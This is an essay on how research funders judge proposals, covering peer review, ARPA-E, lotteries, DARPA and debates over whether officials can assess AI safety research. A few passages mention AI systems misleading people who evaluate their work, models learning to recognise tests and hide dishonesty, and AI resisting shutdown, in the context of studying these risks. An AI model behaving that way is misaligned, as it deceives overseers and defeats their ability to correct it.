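European data appear to show much closer agreement between reviewers, but the measure used ignores how much the proposals themselves differ. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, examined 24,897 proposals to a European Union scheme, each scored by three reviewers working separately. The typical reviewer's score was only 5.4 points from the average on a scale of 100. If most proposals score between 80 and 90, however, reviewers can be within five points of one another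 and still rank them in completely different orders.

Reviewers agree more often about which proposals are weak than about which are strong. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed about funding for 81 to 82 per cent of the poorer applications, but only 33 to 35 per cent of the top-scoring ones. Pairs with more expertise agreed no more often. Part of the gap comes from the scoring scale. The range of unfundable scores was about three times as wide as the fundable range, so two reviewers could differ by a whole grade on a poor application and still both reject it.

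Choosing reviewers differently may not increase agreement much. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) examined 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders to see which factors were associated with agreement, including the reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another. Several were, but most had small effects. *Registered report protocol*, the plan for that study, notes that some disagreement is desirable, since reviewers with different expertise should notice different things.

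### Do reviewers penalise new ideas?

A consistent bias against new ideas would do more harm in a young field than random disagreement, which hurts good and bad proposals alike. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested for this bias in a real grant competition at an American medical school. Researchers submitted 150 short proposals on hormone-related disease. The team randomly assigned 15 to each of 142 senior and junior faculty members, which produced 2,130 scores from 1 to 10. The reviewers did not know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

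A librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords. The team measured a proposal's novelty by the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of 21 million articles. Slightly novel proposals scored a little better than conventional ones, but highly novel proposals scored worse. Reviewers also gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, with a difference of 1.1 points across the full range of distance between reviewer and proposal. The penalty for high novelty was similar in size.

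The finding about expertise is convincing because random assignment determined whether a specialist or an outsider read each proposal. Boudreau and colleagues could not randomly assign novelty, and highly novel proposals differ from conventional ones in other ways too. They also never observed the projects' results, so they could not rule out that novel projects have worse prospects on average. Even if they do, a funder may still want them for their rare large successes, but a reviewer's score from 1 to 10 does not separate a safe, moderately useful project from a long shot.

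The effect of expertise on scores creates a problem for a funder that wants both specialists and outsiders on its panels. When the team recalculated the ranking using only the reviewers whose expertise was closest to each proposal, proposals moved by more than 30 places on average. A proposal that happens to be reviewed by three specialists can lose to a worse one reviewed by three outsiders.

### The results of rejected proposals

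Studies that compare scores with results can follow only the projects that went ahead. Suppose a panel funds 100 of 1,000 proposals. An evaluator can later check whether the highest-scoring winners did better than the other winners, but can't tell from the winners' results whether the panel rejected the ten best projects.

Tracking the rejected applicants solves only part of the problem. Some find money elsewhere, but they are probably not typical. Boudreau and his colleagues cite an estimate that researchers abandon a third to a half of rejected proposals, along with the lines of research behind them. If a rejected project produces nothing, an evaluator cannot tell whether the idea was bad or its author had no money to pursue it.

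Studying only funded proposals can also make reviewers look worse at prediction than they are. Suppose scores and results both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.5 across all applicants. Scores would then explain 25 per cent of the variation in results. Among the top fifth by score, the correlation would fall to about 0.26 and scores would explain only 7 per cent, because these applicants' scores differ much less. On the same assumptions, the 1 per cent that Fang and his colleagues found would correspond to about 4.4 per cent among all applicants. Citations do not follow a bell curve, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that leaving out unfunded proposals accounts for only part of the weak link between scores and results.

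The economists thought it unlikely that the NIH systematically rejected the most promising work, since funded projects with better scores tended to have better results. This reasoning assumes that the trend continues below the cut-off. About 1 per cent of the grants in their data had scores worse than the 50th percentile, and these did better than their scores implied. Officials had presumably funded them as exceptions, so they are weak evidence about the average rejected proposal, but they show that the panels had marked down some good projects.

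### Letting programme directors choose

ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's version of DARPA, lets its officials depart from reviewers' scores. It hires technical experts as programme directors for three-year terms. Outside reviewers score each full proposal from 1 to 5 on several criteria, and applicants may respond to their comments. The programme director then recommends which proposals to fund. DARPA's managers can choose projects without such reviews. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) suggests that ARPA-E collects them because clean energy is more politically vulnerable than defence.

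Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, used the reviews to work out what ARPA-E would have funded if it had followed the scores. They studied 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, of which the agency selected 31 per cent. For a programme that funded nine proposals, for example, they drew a line under the nine with the highest average scores and counted how many of the funded proposals fell below it. Of 165 finished projects, which cost $393 million, 55 per cent came from below the line. If the directors had ignored the scores completely, the figure would have been closer to 69 per cent.

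Directors also seemed to prefer proposals that divided the reviewers. Goldstein and Kearney estimate that a proposal with scores of 2, 3.5 and 5 was about 20 percentage points more likely to win funding than one in the same programme with three scores of 3.5, although the averages are equal. This preference was no longer statistically significant when they excluded proposals with fewer than three reviews. They found more robust evidence that directors favoured proposals that at least one reviewer rated highly, even when another reviewer gave a low score.

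The reviewers' comments suggest that panels don't always dislike risk. Reviewers who called a proposal "risky" or "ambitious" gave it higher scores on average, perhaps because ARPA-E had asked for bold ideas. Goldstein and Kearney also tested whether any of 15 words in the reviews helped to predict the directors' choices after controlling for the average score. Only "creative" did, and it appeared in just 2 per cent of reviews, so it can explain few of the decisions.

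Funded projects that had scored below the cut-off did about as well as the others in their first few years. Goldstein and Kearney found no significant difference in the chance of publishing a paper, applying for a patent or attracting commercial interest. In one of their other comparisons, however, projects that would have missed the cut-off if judged by their lowest score were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application.

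With only 165 projects, the study could easily have missed a large difference. The margin of error for publications runs from about 20 percentage points worse to 9 points better, and it is wider for patent applications. Goldstein and Kearney could not observe the high-scoring proposals that the directors rejected, which might have done better than the ones they chose. They also note that ARPA-E's real aim is to transform the energy system, which would take decades. Kearney invests for a firm that backs some ARPA-E companies and so has an interest in the agency's reputation.

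The low-scoring projects did not do clearly worse in their early results, as they should have if the scores were a strong guide. Either the scores carried little information, or the directors knew something that offset the low scores, such as which reviewers were commenting outside their field. The study cannot separate these explanations. ARPA-E can also end projects that miss their milestones, so the results may reflect management as much as selection. Discretion does not always improve on peer review. In American biomedical funding, peer review has predicted high-quality science and researchers' later independence better than officials' discretion has.

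### Choosing by lottery

If reviewers can identify weak proposals but cannot rank the good ones, an agency could use a partial lottery, in which reviewers reject proposals below a minimum standard and the agency funds a random selection of the rest. Fang and his colleagues recommended that the NIH consider this, and noted that New Zealand's Health Research Council already used a lottery for one of its grant programmes.

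The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, has used a partial lottery for its small research grants since 2022. According to *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), about 60 per cent of applicants pass the quality check and enter the draw in each round. Applications have risen from about 600 a round to over 1,100. In the 2025–26 round, the Academy made 244 awards of up to £10,000 each, and 19 per cent of applicants succeeded. If 60 per cent passed the check again, each applicant who passed had roughly a one-in-three chance in the draw.

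The share of applications from researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 13 to 19 per cent, and their share of awards rose from 11 to 17 per cent. Because the two rose together, most of the change probably came from who applied rather than the draw. Campus Morning Mail's *brits trial lucky dip for research funding* reported an analysis of earlier rounds, which found that random selection would not have changed the distribution of awards by ethnicity, gender, institution or region. The trial had no comparison group, so other causes may also have contributed to the rise in applications.

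These figures don't show whether the lottery picked better or worse research. The academy extended the trial to 2028 partly because the grants last up to two years and it needed more time to collect results. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reports that rejected applicants have found the outcome easier to accept. Davies and Ingram studied a partial lottery for money to improve research culture in *Sceptics and champions* (2025), and found that participants worried about fairness, bluntness and a possible loss of quality.

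The worry that a lottery would lower quality has some basis, because a draw ignores whatever reviewers can tell about the best proposals. An agency could fund the few clear favourites outright and draw lots among the rest. It could also fund a small random sample of rejected proposals, limited to those that were safe and legal, to learn how they would have turned out. Most ministers would be reluctant to defend spending public money on projects that the agency's own reviewers had advised against.

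### When reviewers do not share standards

All these methods become harder to use when reviewers disagree about what counts as good work. On a panel of six AI safety researchers, three might favor experiments on current models and three might favor mathematical theory. If the experimenters give an experimental project 9 and a theoretical one 3, and the theorists do the reverse, both projects average 6. A minor project that all six consider harmless could then win with 6.5, although nobody thinks it is the best.

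Adding more reviewers in the same proportion would not change the result, because the disagreement is not random. Replacing one theorist with an experimenter would raise the experimental project's average to 7 and make it the winner. The official who appoints the panel would therefore decide the outcome before anyone read a proposal. British panels that judge AI safety grants have the same problem, even when their members are careful.

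A rule of funding every proposal with a strong supporter would accept both of the projects that the panel's average rejected. ARPA-E's directors seem to have leaned towards this approach, but they were choosing among projects with concrete targets. Its programme for electric-car batteries, for example, had a target of $250 per kilowatt-hour or less, when the usual cost was $800 to $1,200. If a reviewer's favourite missed that target, everyone could see it. Without such a target, every school of thought can keep supporting its own projects, and the official still has to decide which schools to fund.

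A lottery also requires agreement on a minimum standard. Letting each school veto proposals would exclude both of the projects that scored 9 and 3, while letting each school admit proposals would put both in the draw, along with some that most of the field considers worthless. The more permissive rule makes sense when missing one great success is worse than funding many failures, but it spreads the money more thinly. Under either rule, a funder can keep each reviewer's scores and reasons, not just the average, so that if results arrive it can check whose standards predicted them.

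## Why might officials be unable to judge AI safety research?

Several writers in the field argue that a government could recruit excellent reviewers, average their scores correctly and still choose the wrong AI safety projects. Their reasons differ, so an official who can answer one may not be able to answer another. Most of these writers post on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about alignment takes place, and they make their arguments in essays and comments more often than in journals. Researchers also benefit from the idea that outsiders cannot judge them, which is a good reason to check each step of these arguments.

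### Credentials from fields with quick feedback

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), its founder Eliezer Yudkowsky listed his reasons for expecting artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, to kill everyone. One was that he expected paying brilliant people from other fields to work on alignment to fail. Brilliant people are easy to identify in fields with quick feedback, where good results are soon recognised, but they may not excel without that feedback, and newcomers don't know where the real difficulties lie. He thought that neither they nor the funders who hired them would be able to tell good alignment work from bad.

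In the same MIRI essay, Yudkowsky gave an example of how slowly people can find even a simple solution. For decades, most neural networks used an S-shaped function, the sigmoid, to set how strongly each artificial neuron responds to its input. Researchers eventually found that a cruder function, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, worked better. Yudkowsky thinks people could solve alignment too if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he expects the first critical attempt to be the only one. Retries also show whose judgement is reliable, so without them officials can't decide whom to trust by checking who was right last time.

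Outside credentials are probably more useful than Yudkowsky allows, because much alignment research now consists of experiments on language models. Someone who has trained neural networks for ten years can spot a missing control group in a safety paper as easily as in any other. They may not know whether the experiment matters for systems that nobody has built yet, but insiders disagree about that. Some of Yudkowsky's critics within the field also find it strange that he expects so little of anyone who did not notice the problem unprompted. Climate engineers, for example, are not required to have discovered global warming themselves.

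Yudkowsky added that funders could not judge the work unless he evaluated it for them, which he lacked the stamina to do. But if outsiders such as officials cannot recognise a good judge of alignment research, they cannot tell whether Yudkowsky is one. He was a little more hopeful about funders promising to pay large sums for good work after it is produced. They would not have to predict who will succeed, but somebody would still have to recognise the good work.

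### Deferring to the experts

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, wrote in the comments under his post *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding Limited Right Now* (2023) that he would rather have no funding than public funding. He argued that the politician who makes the top-level decision nearly always understands nothing about the subject, and so will either spend the money for political reasons or defer to the consensus experts. In alignment, the quality of that consensus is in doubt.

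Appointing someone to choose the experts doesn't solve the problem, because the politician has to choose that person too. Consulting more experts may not help either. Suppose 60 per cent of a field's researchers have sound standards and an official picks five researchers at random. The chance that most of them have sound standards is 68 per cent, and it rises to 85 per cent if the official picks 25. But if only 40 per cent of the field's researchers have sound standards, the same increase in panel size lowers the chance from 32 to 15 per cent. The official cannot tell from the panel's vote whether most of the field has sound standards.

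Wentworth fears that alignment could become the worse kind because, he claims in *The Median Researcher Problem*, ideas spread through a field according to what its median researchers think of them, not what its best researchers know. In his example, most people in a field understand statistics badly. A few may see that a popular study is worthless, but the others will keep citing it.

Several readers disagreed with him. One thought that a small share of researchers has most of the influence in any field, and another that laboratory heads matter more than their staff. A third remembered a researcher who admitted that his or her field rested on shaky foundations but saw no way to change its practices, which suggests bad incentives more than ignorance. Middling engineers also copy better ones, because they can see whose machines work. If so, a field's health depends at least as much on whether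 people can see which of its products work as on its median researcher's ability.

Politicians defer to experts in every science, and a participant in the 2023 thread pointed out that universities support plenty of specialised, long-term research that politicians don't understand. This is the best reply to Wentworth, but it is weaker for fields where experts' mistakes are rarely corrected. A health minister can defer to vaccine researchers because failed trials have corrected the researchers' mistakes for generations. AI safety researchers get some correction like this when they work on existing systems, but very little when they reason about future ones.

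Officials have already relied on experts to tell them what AI safety research to ask for. *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), by Open Philanthropy, which became the field's largest funder, reports that an NSF programme director contacted Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, partly because of an open letter on research priorities. Russell argued for including language similar to the letter's in an NSF call for proposals. He takes the dangers of AI seriously. If the director had contacted an equally eminent professor who did not, the call might have left them out.

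### Easy problems and important ones

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), Wentworth compares most AI safety researchers to the drunk in the joke who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. He imagines two graduates on short grants. Alice studies how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows, even when people can no longer trust their sensors. After a few months she understands why this is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to governance. Bob studies debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and produces small but tangible results. His funders cannot easily measure whether his work will help humanity survive, but they can see that he has produced something, so they renew his grant.

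A field can change a great deal in this way without any single decision looking foolish. Suppose 100 people work on hard problems and 100 on easy ones, and each year funders renew only the grants that have produced results. If 50 per cent of the people on hard problems have results each year, compared with 90 per cent of those on easy problems, then after three rounds about 13 people are left on hard problems and 73 on easy ones. The share working on hard problems has fallen from half to 15 per cent.

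Wentworth thinks company executives choose ideas in a similar way. A chief executive who wants to build AGI first will tend to adopt whichever safety thinker's views seem most compatible with racing. A minister who needs something to announce within a year has a similar reason to prefer Bob.

However, the selection model does not show that Bob is wasting his time, and Wentworth concedes that the easy problems could be the right ones. That depends on whether today's methods will carry over to stronger systems. AI safety researchers disagree about this, and Wentworth mostly assumes his own view. Researchers in other sciences have often reached hard problems through easier ones. Geneticists worked out much of heredity by studying peas and fruit flies before they could say anything useful about human disease.

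Wentworth also has a weaker theory about individuals. He thinks that people who glimpse a hard problem and see no way to approach it flinch from it within seconds and find a justification afterwards. He admits that he is speculating about what other researchers are thinking. He also expects anyone who loses one justification to find another, so almost nothing a researcher could say in reply would count against the theory.

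He proposes recruiting people with roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist, whatever their degree, and letting them form a community mostly separate from the existing field. He reports that physicists who grasp the hard parts of alignment tend to see ways to start on them at once. Yudkowsky had warned funders against expecting great alignment work from people who had excelled in other fields. Both men think the field is failing, but they could easily recommend different people to an official who asked whom to fund.

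### Good work lost among weak work

In the 2023 thread, a sceptical reader asked Wentworth how the field could make less progress with $100 billion a year. He answered that people with projects only nominally about alignment would flood in and soon make up over 90 per cent of the field. They would review each other's proposals, and their standards for success would lose any connection with usefulness. He illustrated this with a story about a farmer who forces a leprechaun to reveal which tree his gold lies under. The farmer ties a ribbon round the tree, goes to fetch a shovel, and returns to find a ribbon on every tree in the forest.

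Some arithmetic shows when this would do harm. Suppose a field has 20 useful projects and 20 useless ones, and reviewers approve 80 per cent of the useful and 20 per cent of the useless. They approve 20 projects, of which 16 are useful. Now add 180 useless projects. Approving at the same rates, the reviewers pass 56 projects, and only 29 per cent of those are useful. If the funder can pay for all 56, the same 16 useful projects go ahead and the extra money is wasted. If it can pay for only 20 and chooses them at random from the 56, about six will be useful. A newcomer who picks a supervisor from the approved list will probably pick one whose project is useless.

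Wentworth compares alignment with cancer research, where he thinks a politically declared war on the disease drew in a great deal of poor work. He finds it plausible that if funding fell by 90%, cancer drugs would pass clinical trials about as often as other drugs, and patients would benefit roughly as much as they do now. That seems optimistic, because if a tenth as many drugs entered trials, the pass rate would have to rise tenfold to yield as many treatments. He agrees that cancer researchers have made steady progress anyway, because trials eventually show which treatments work. Alignment researchers have no equivalent test, so he expects an influx of poor work to do more damage in their field.

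Other participants doubted that the source of the money was to blame. One pointed out that machine learning is a huge field that still makes good progress, and believed that most of its funding is public. Another cited France, which has unusually many permanent, publicly funded research posts and whose mathematicians have won about a fifth of all Fields Medals, the best-known prize in mathematics. But mathematicians can check each other's proofs, and machine-learning researchers can run each other's code. Both examples therefore suggest that public money does little harm in fields where researchers can detect mistakes, and leave open its effect in other fields.

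Public attention might be more dangerous to a research field than public money. A reader of Wentworth's post on the median researcher observed that people badly want answers from psychology and nutrition, so they reward anyone who claims to have them. The reader thought planetary science was sound, despite its scanty evidence, because it attracts little public attention. AI safety is closer to nutrition in this respect, and a government that announces a large programme with a deadline will increase the public demand for answers.

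Wentworth's conclusion is also milder than his opening remark. He expected public funding to do net harm mainly because it would speed up research that makes AI more powerful. Setting that aside, he was unsure whether a large amount of money, handed out indiscriminately, would do more good than harm. He was confident only that the benefit would be at most a tenth of what one would predict by scaling up today's results in proportion to the funding. A programme that achieved a tenth of the predicted benefit could still be worth funding.

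### Problems that officials do not see

Wei Dai's argument would apply even if officials judged every proposal correctly. In *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, he assumes that company leaders and policymakers are unlikely to allow the release of an AI system while they can see an unsolved safety problem. Once researchers solve the legible problems, meaning those that leaders understand, the leaders will allow the release even if illegible problems remain. Research on legible problems therefore brings the release closer, much as research on more powerful AI does. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value for humanity's survival.

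For example, suppose that leaders understand problem A, which researchers will solve in 2032, but not problem B, which will take until 2035. They release the system when A is solved, three years too early. If a government pours money into A and researchers solve it by 2030, the release comes five years too early. This could happen even if every grant went to a sound project on a real danger.

The argument is weakest in assuming that leaders will wait. If competition would push a company to release a system despite a known, serious chance of catastrophe, solving problem A simply makes that release safer. Legibility is also a matter of degree, and people who work on a half-understood problem often find clearer ways to explain it.

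A comment under *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* suggests that the most important illegible problem may be that leaders don't realise they should look beyond the problems they can understand. An official who accepted this could reserve part of a budget for research that officials cannot follow, but would have to choose the recipients on trust. In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Dai finds some hope in the idea that future AI advisers might understand what today's leaders cannot. But many of the problems are philosophical, so that hope depends on the advisers being competent at philosophy, which is one of the problems he lists.

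### Is research easier to check than to do?

People can often recognise a good answer that they could not have found. Anyone can check a completed sudoku in a minute or two, even if solving it would have taken an hour. Computer scientists use the name NP for a large class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows a quick way to solve the hardest of these problems. If alignment research is like this, a government needs assessors who can check the research competently, even if they could not have produced it themselves.

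Wentworth's counterexample shows that checking work can be harder than producing it. Writing a computer program that eventually stops is easy, but checking whether someone else's program will stop can be much harder. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine this for every program.

A funder can often avoid Wentworth's trap by asking for evidence along with the product. If a program stops, its author can supply a record of the whole run, which a checker can follow step by step provided the run is not too long. Mathematicians likewise expect a proof with every theorem, rather than working out for themselves whether it is true. Alignment researchers have not agreed on what form of evidence to demand. A mathematician could confirm every line of a proof about idealised agents without learning whether any real AI system resembles them.

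*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, considers which kinds of alignment research people can evaluate, in order to judge whether they could hand the research over to AI systems. Evaluating the AI systems' work would be harder than the official's task, because there would be a great deal of it and the AI may be trying to mislead the evaluator. Carlsmith thought people could evaluate empirical alignment research, such as experiments on models, in much the same way as other experimental science. He considered conceptual research harder to evaluate and was less hopeful about automating it.

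Some safety experiments fall between empirical and conceptual research. Suppose a team trains a model to be honest, and its rate of lying in test conversations falls from 30 to 5 per cent. Another laboratory can repeat the test and confirm the fall. But the model may have become more honest, or it may only have become better at recognising tests. To tell which, a reviewer needs further experiments or an argument about how models learn. Officials who fund empirical research will therefore still face some conceptual questions, though they will face fewer and have more data to help answer them.

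### Do private funders judge any better?

Officials' difficulty in judging AI safety research is a reason to prefer private funding only if private funders judge it better. Wentworth thought private funders had done better, because the people who funded alignment before it became fashionable understood the problem well enough to see that it mattered. Another participant in the thread, who had talked to funders, thought that most AI safety grants depended on superficial signs and that grantmakers rarely examined the technical details closely.

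Open Philanthropy's 2017 review provides some evidence. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, invited proposals for research on making AI robust and beneficial. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to the funding, and 37 projects received grants. About a year and a half into the projects, the foundation tried to work out what its contribution had achieved.

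Daniel Dewey had helped FLI run the competition before joining the foundation to lead its work on AI risk. He thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. He and his colleagues thought another nine were promising enough that the foundation might have funded them directly. They probably would not have funded the six projects on policy and strategy. Eight more grants had gone to people or groups in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money, and the foundation thought these recipients might well have pursued similar projects anyway.

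Dewey had relatively low confidence in his ratings, since the foundation had not evaluated the projects in depth. The foundation was a well-informed private funder with an expert on its staff, and the 37 projects it was judging were already under way. A thorough evaluation might have produced firmer opinions, so the review is better evidence that judging this research is time-consuming than that it is impossible. Howie Lempel, the foundation's main contact for the competition, thought its influence had been worth the money but was less sure it had been worth his own time.

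About eight of the 37 projects were below the funding line when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Judging by their first-year reports, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Open Philanthropy did not give comparable figures for the other 29, so readers cannot tell whether the projects above the line did better.

The selection process depended heavily on individuals. Dario Amodei, then one of the foundation's scientific advisers and now head of Anthropic, sat on the review panel and argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round. Ten did, and the foundation thought they would not have advanced without him. Four of them won grants, which the foundation took as a sign that his presence had helped. But reviewers also made that later decision, and their approval is weak evidence that a project will produce anything.

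The review also gives some support to Wentworth's fear about weak work. It expresses increased concern that applicants would relabel their existing research as AI safety and then carry on as before. This had happened, or seemed likely to, in a privately backed competition where many grants averaged only about $60,000 a year. FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers by its grantees and 87 workshops they had organised or attended, but researchers who had only relabelled old work could have added to either total. Outsiders cannot check the foundation's own ratings, because it mostly avoided naming projects to protect reputations. FLI staff also read the review before publication.

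Later figures suggest that private funders had too few people to judge research. According to a participant in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding Limited Right Now*, Open Philanthropy spent over $70 million on 53 AI safety grants in 2022, while the Long-Term Future Fund, whose grantmakers apparently worked part-time, spent about $5 million on 135. The same participant thought a well-known organisation might find it easier to get $1 million from Open Philanthropy than an individual would to get $10,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, because both grants take similar effort and the organisation has a reputation. Open Philanthropy staff had told another participant that they lacked enough qualified grantmakers to hand out money fast enough.

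Governments can hire specialists, as ARPA-E does for clean energy, though AI companies will often offer them more money. The gap in expertise between public and private funders may be smaller than it looks. In *AI Safety is Extremely Bottlenecked on Grantmakers*, someone who runs a grantmaking team writes that its generalist posts often suit people straight out of university, while some specialist posts, such as those on information security or China, require experience. Four early-career recruits had each directed a great deal of money within 18 months. A ministry could hire people with similar backgrounds. But the amount of money a grantmaker directs doesn't measure the quality of the research, and a specialist from one school of thought will probably judge research by that school's standards.

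### When an official's doubt is correct

An official who sees no value in a piece of alignment theory may be right. Some researchers in the field complain that its theorists protect their ideas from any test that could prove them wrong. They think theorists use words like "pre-paradigmatic" to excuse a lack of results, and that many of the best-known ideas cannot be tested until AI systems have begun a rapid rise in power. A failed prediction would then come too late to inform grant decisions.

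In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers, compared with perhaps 100,000 people working on making AI more capable. He complained that many of the 300 were doing speculative theory with little connection to real models. He thought most of the rest were doing loosely related work or developing techniques that would predictably fail on superhuman systems. On his account, an official who rejected a randomly chosen proposal that year would usually have been right.

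A bad theory can survive because high-status researchers support it. If researchers cannot measure the quality of work directly, they may judge it by whether prominent people approve, and people become prominent by doing the kind of work that wins approval, so newcomers learn to agree. An official who defers to the most respected researchers will reinforce this pattern, while one who asks naive questions about evidence may help the field.

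A reader of *The Median Researcher Problem* argued that a field in which famous results fail to replicate is healthier than one in which such failures could never happen, and thought LessWrong sometimes came close to the second kind. Even parapsychologists tested their claims. In a 1968 experiment, a subject who reported out-of-body experiences apparently read a hidden number while asleep, but later attempts failed to reproduce the result. An official with no knowledge of parapsychology could have understood both the claim and the failure.

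An idea can be valuable before anyone knows how to test it. Long before modern language models existed, theorists argued that a system pursuing almost any goal would have a reason to stop people from switching it off. Researchers can now give a model the chance to prevent its own shutdown and count how often it does so. Critics can also challenge a theory without an experiment, by describing one case in which the proposed method would fail.

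Officials could therefore ask applicants what result or counterexample, within the grant period, would lead them to abandon their idea. A theorist with no answer might still be right, but the official would have no grounds for preferring that theory to its rivals. But this question favours work on existing systems, which Wentworth thinks is already too common. Another suggestion from within the field is to give assessors two anonymous proposals and ask which has the better answer to each possible safety problem. Anonymity would prevent assessors from rewarding a famous name, although they would still need some idea of what a good answer looks like.

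### Which arguments apply to the whole field

Politicians' lack of expertise affects every kind of AI safety research, empirical as well as theoretical, since few of them could follow a paper on adversarial robustness. Researchers in any area might relabel other work as safety research, but the risk is probably greater in empirical work, where it is easy to describe an ordinary machine-learning experiment that way. Funders' preference for visible results can push researchers away from difficult experiments as well as difficult theory. Officials can usually find out whether an empirical study was sound, but not whether its findings will hold for much stronger systems.

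Yudkowsky's claim that accomplished outsiders cannot tell good work from bad is persuasive mainly for conceptual research. In empirical research, a machine-learning expert with no background in AI safety can rerun an attack on a model and see whether the defence holds. Deference is also less of a problem, because an official can rely on a result that both rival schools have reproduced. Conceptual researchers seldom have such results. Checking their work can take nearly as much understanding as producing it, and some of their theories may be impossible to test before it is too late.

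Dai's argument is about problems that leaders do not understand, and many of his examples are philosophical. If he is right, a government cannot avoid the danger by funding only research that it can check, because the danger would come from the problems that such research leaves out.

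## How does the DARPA model work, and when does cutting most projects beat picking a few?

An official who cannot tell in advance which projects are good can fund several, wait for early results and stop paying for those that look weak. DARPA is the best-known funder with the power to do this. How much this approach helps depends mainly on how well early results predict final ones.

### How an ARPA programme runs

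The US Department of Defense founded DARPA, originally called ARPA, in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, to help the country avoid further technological surprises. By 2018 about 100 programme managers oversaw roughly $3 billion a year of outside research, according to Azoulay and colleagues. They say the managers' wide powers go together with the agency's freedom from most bureaucracy. They suspect that a funder who copies only some of these practices will do worse, but knew of no research testing this.

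A programme manager usually comes from a university, a company or another part of government and stays for three to five years. Designing a programme can take up to half of a three-year term at ARPA-E, so most programme directors there create only one and also look after projects their predecessors chose. The short term attracts ambitious people and gives them little time to build a permanent constituency. It also means many leave before anyone knows whether their programme worked, and a failure need not affect their next job.

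The new manager looks for what ARPA-E calls "white space", which can be an idea few people have explored or a gap between other funders' programmes. In *ARPA*, a presentation on the agency's methods, Fuchs quotes a DARPA manager's story about chips made from silicon and germanium. A researcher showed the manager how an electrical property of the material changed with the share of germanium, but had only two data points. The manager replied that "two dots don't make a program" and asked for a third. A chart arrived by fax the next day, and the researcher received a small grant. The manager also rang a contact at IBM, learned that people there were pursuing the same idea, and gave them about $2 million. Few peer-review panels could act so quickly. But people tend to tell such stories about ideas that worked, so readers can learn little from them about how often similar ideas failed.

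A proposal should answer a set of questions named after George Heilmeier, who directed DARPA from 1975 to 1977. What are you trying to do, stated without jargon? How do people do it today, and what limits them? What is new in your approach, and why should it succeed? Who would care, and what difference would success make? What are the risks, how much will it cost and how long will it take? What tests, midway and at the end, will show whether it has worked?

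An official without technical training can judge some of the answers, such as whether the aim makes sense in plain English, but judging the reasons a new approach should succeed takes expertise. The question about exams is the most useful for a funder who intends to cut projects, because applicants have to name the evidence before they have a reason to explain it away. But applicants can propose an exam they know they will pass, so someone has to check whether passing it would show real progress.

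ARPA-E's directors pitch their programmes to colleagues, who are supposed to attack the idea and not the person. Several former directors told the National Academies' review committee that the worst response to a first pitch was no challenge at all (*An Assessment of ARPA-E*, 2017). The agency usually sets a technical target for each programme it approves. Applicants to a 2010 programme on storing electricity for the grid had to project a cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour. That figure later became an informal benchmark for the whole industry, according to Azoulay and colleagues, so an official's choice of target can influence people who never apply for funding.

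The manager then chooses the teams, with or without outside reviews, and sometimes helps to assemble them. In the 1960s Robert Taylor, an ARPA manager, awarded the contract for ARPANET, the network that led to the internet, to a group that included the small firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman. He chose the group over Raytheon, a large defence contractor, because he thought it was a better cultural fit. The network was a success, but an auditor would probably object to that reason.

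Before work starts, each ARPA-E team agrees a budget, a timetable and technical milestones with its director. The average award is $2.3 million, and projects initially run for six months to four years. The team reports its progress every quarter, and the director can change the milestones, add or cut time or money, or end the project. DARPA also requires quarterly reports, but the agency's directors have differed over how strictly to use them. In the 1960s and 1990s, DARPA mostly chose good people and gave them freedom. Heilmeier, and later Tony Tether, who was director from 2001 to 2008, emphasised "go/no-go" reviews, at which a team that has missed its target can lose its funding.

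Close management may discourage the exploration that the agency wants. Azoulay and colleagues cite research on the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a charity that lets the biomedical scientists it funds choose and change their research directions. These scientists published more high-impact papers than similarly qualified scientists whose NIH grants had predefined aims. Azoulay and colleagues reply that in the ARPA model the programme manager does the exploring, by choosing a neglected area and several uncertain ways into it. That is plausible, but the whole programme then depends on one person's judgement.

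### Where the model fits

Azoulay and colleagues think the DARPA model suits research with a practical mission and measurable goals. They doubt that it suits the BRAIN Initiative, an American programme to revolutionise understanding of the human brain, because nobody has a practical way to measure that understanding. They also rule out research with no practical aim, such as high-energy physics.

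The technology should also be at an early stage. Performance often follows an S-shaped curve as research effort accumulates. It improves slowly at first, then rapidly, then slowly again as the technology nears its limits. The DARPA model is meant for technologies near the start of this curve, which exist but which few people have explored, and is not needed for small improvements to mature designs.

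Finally, the model is most useful where private companies would not bring a good idea to market on their own. New energy technologies need a lot of capital and must compete with established suppliers immediately. In drug development, by contrast, start-ups routinely take a compound through early trials and sell it to a larger company. Many AI safety methods are new enough to meet the early-stage condition, but few have a target as clear as dollars per kilowatt-hour.

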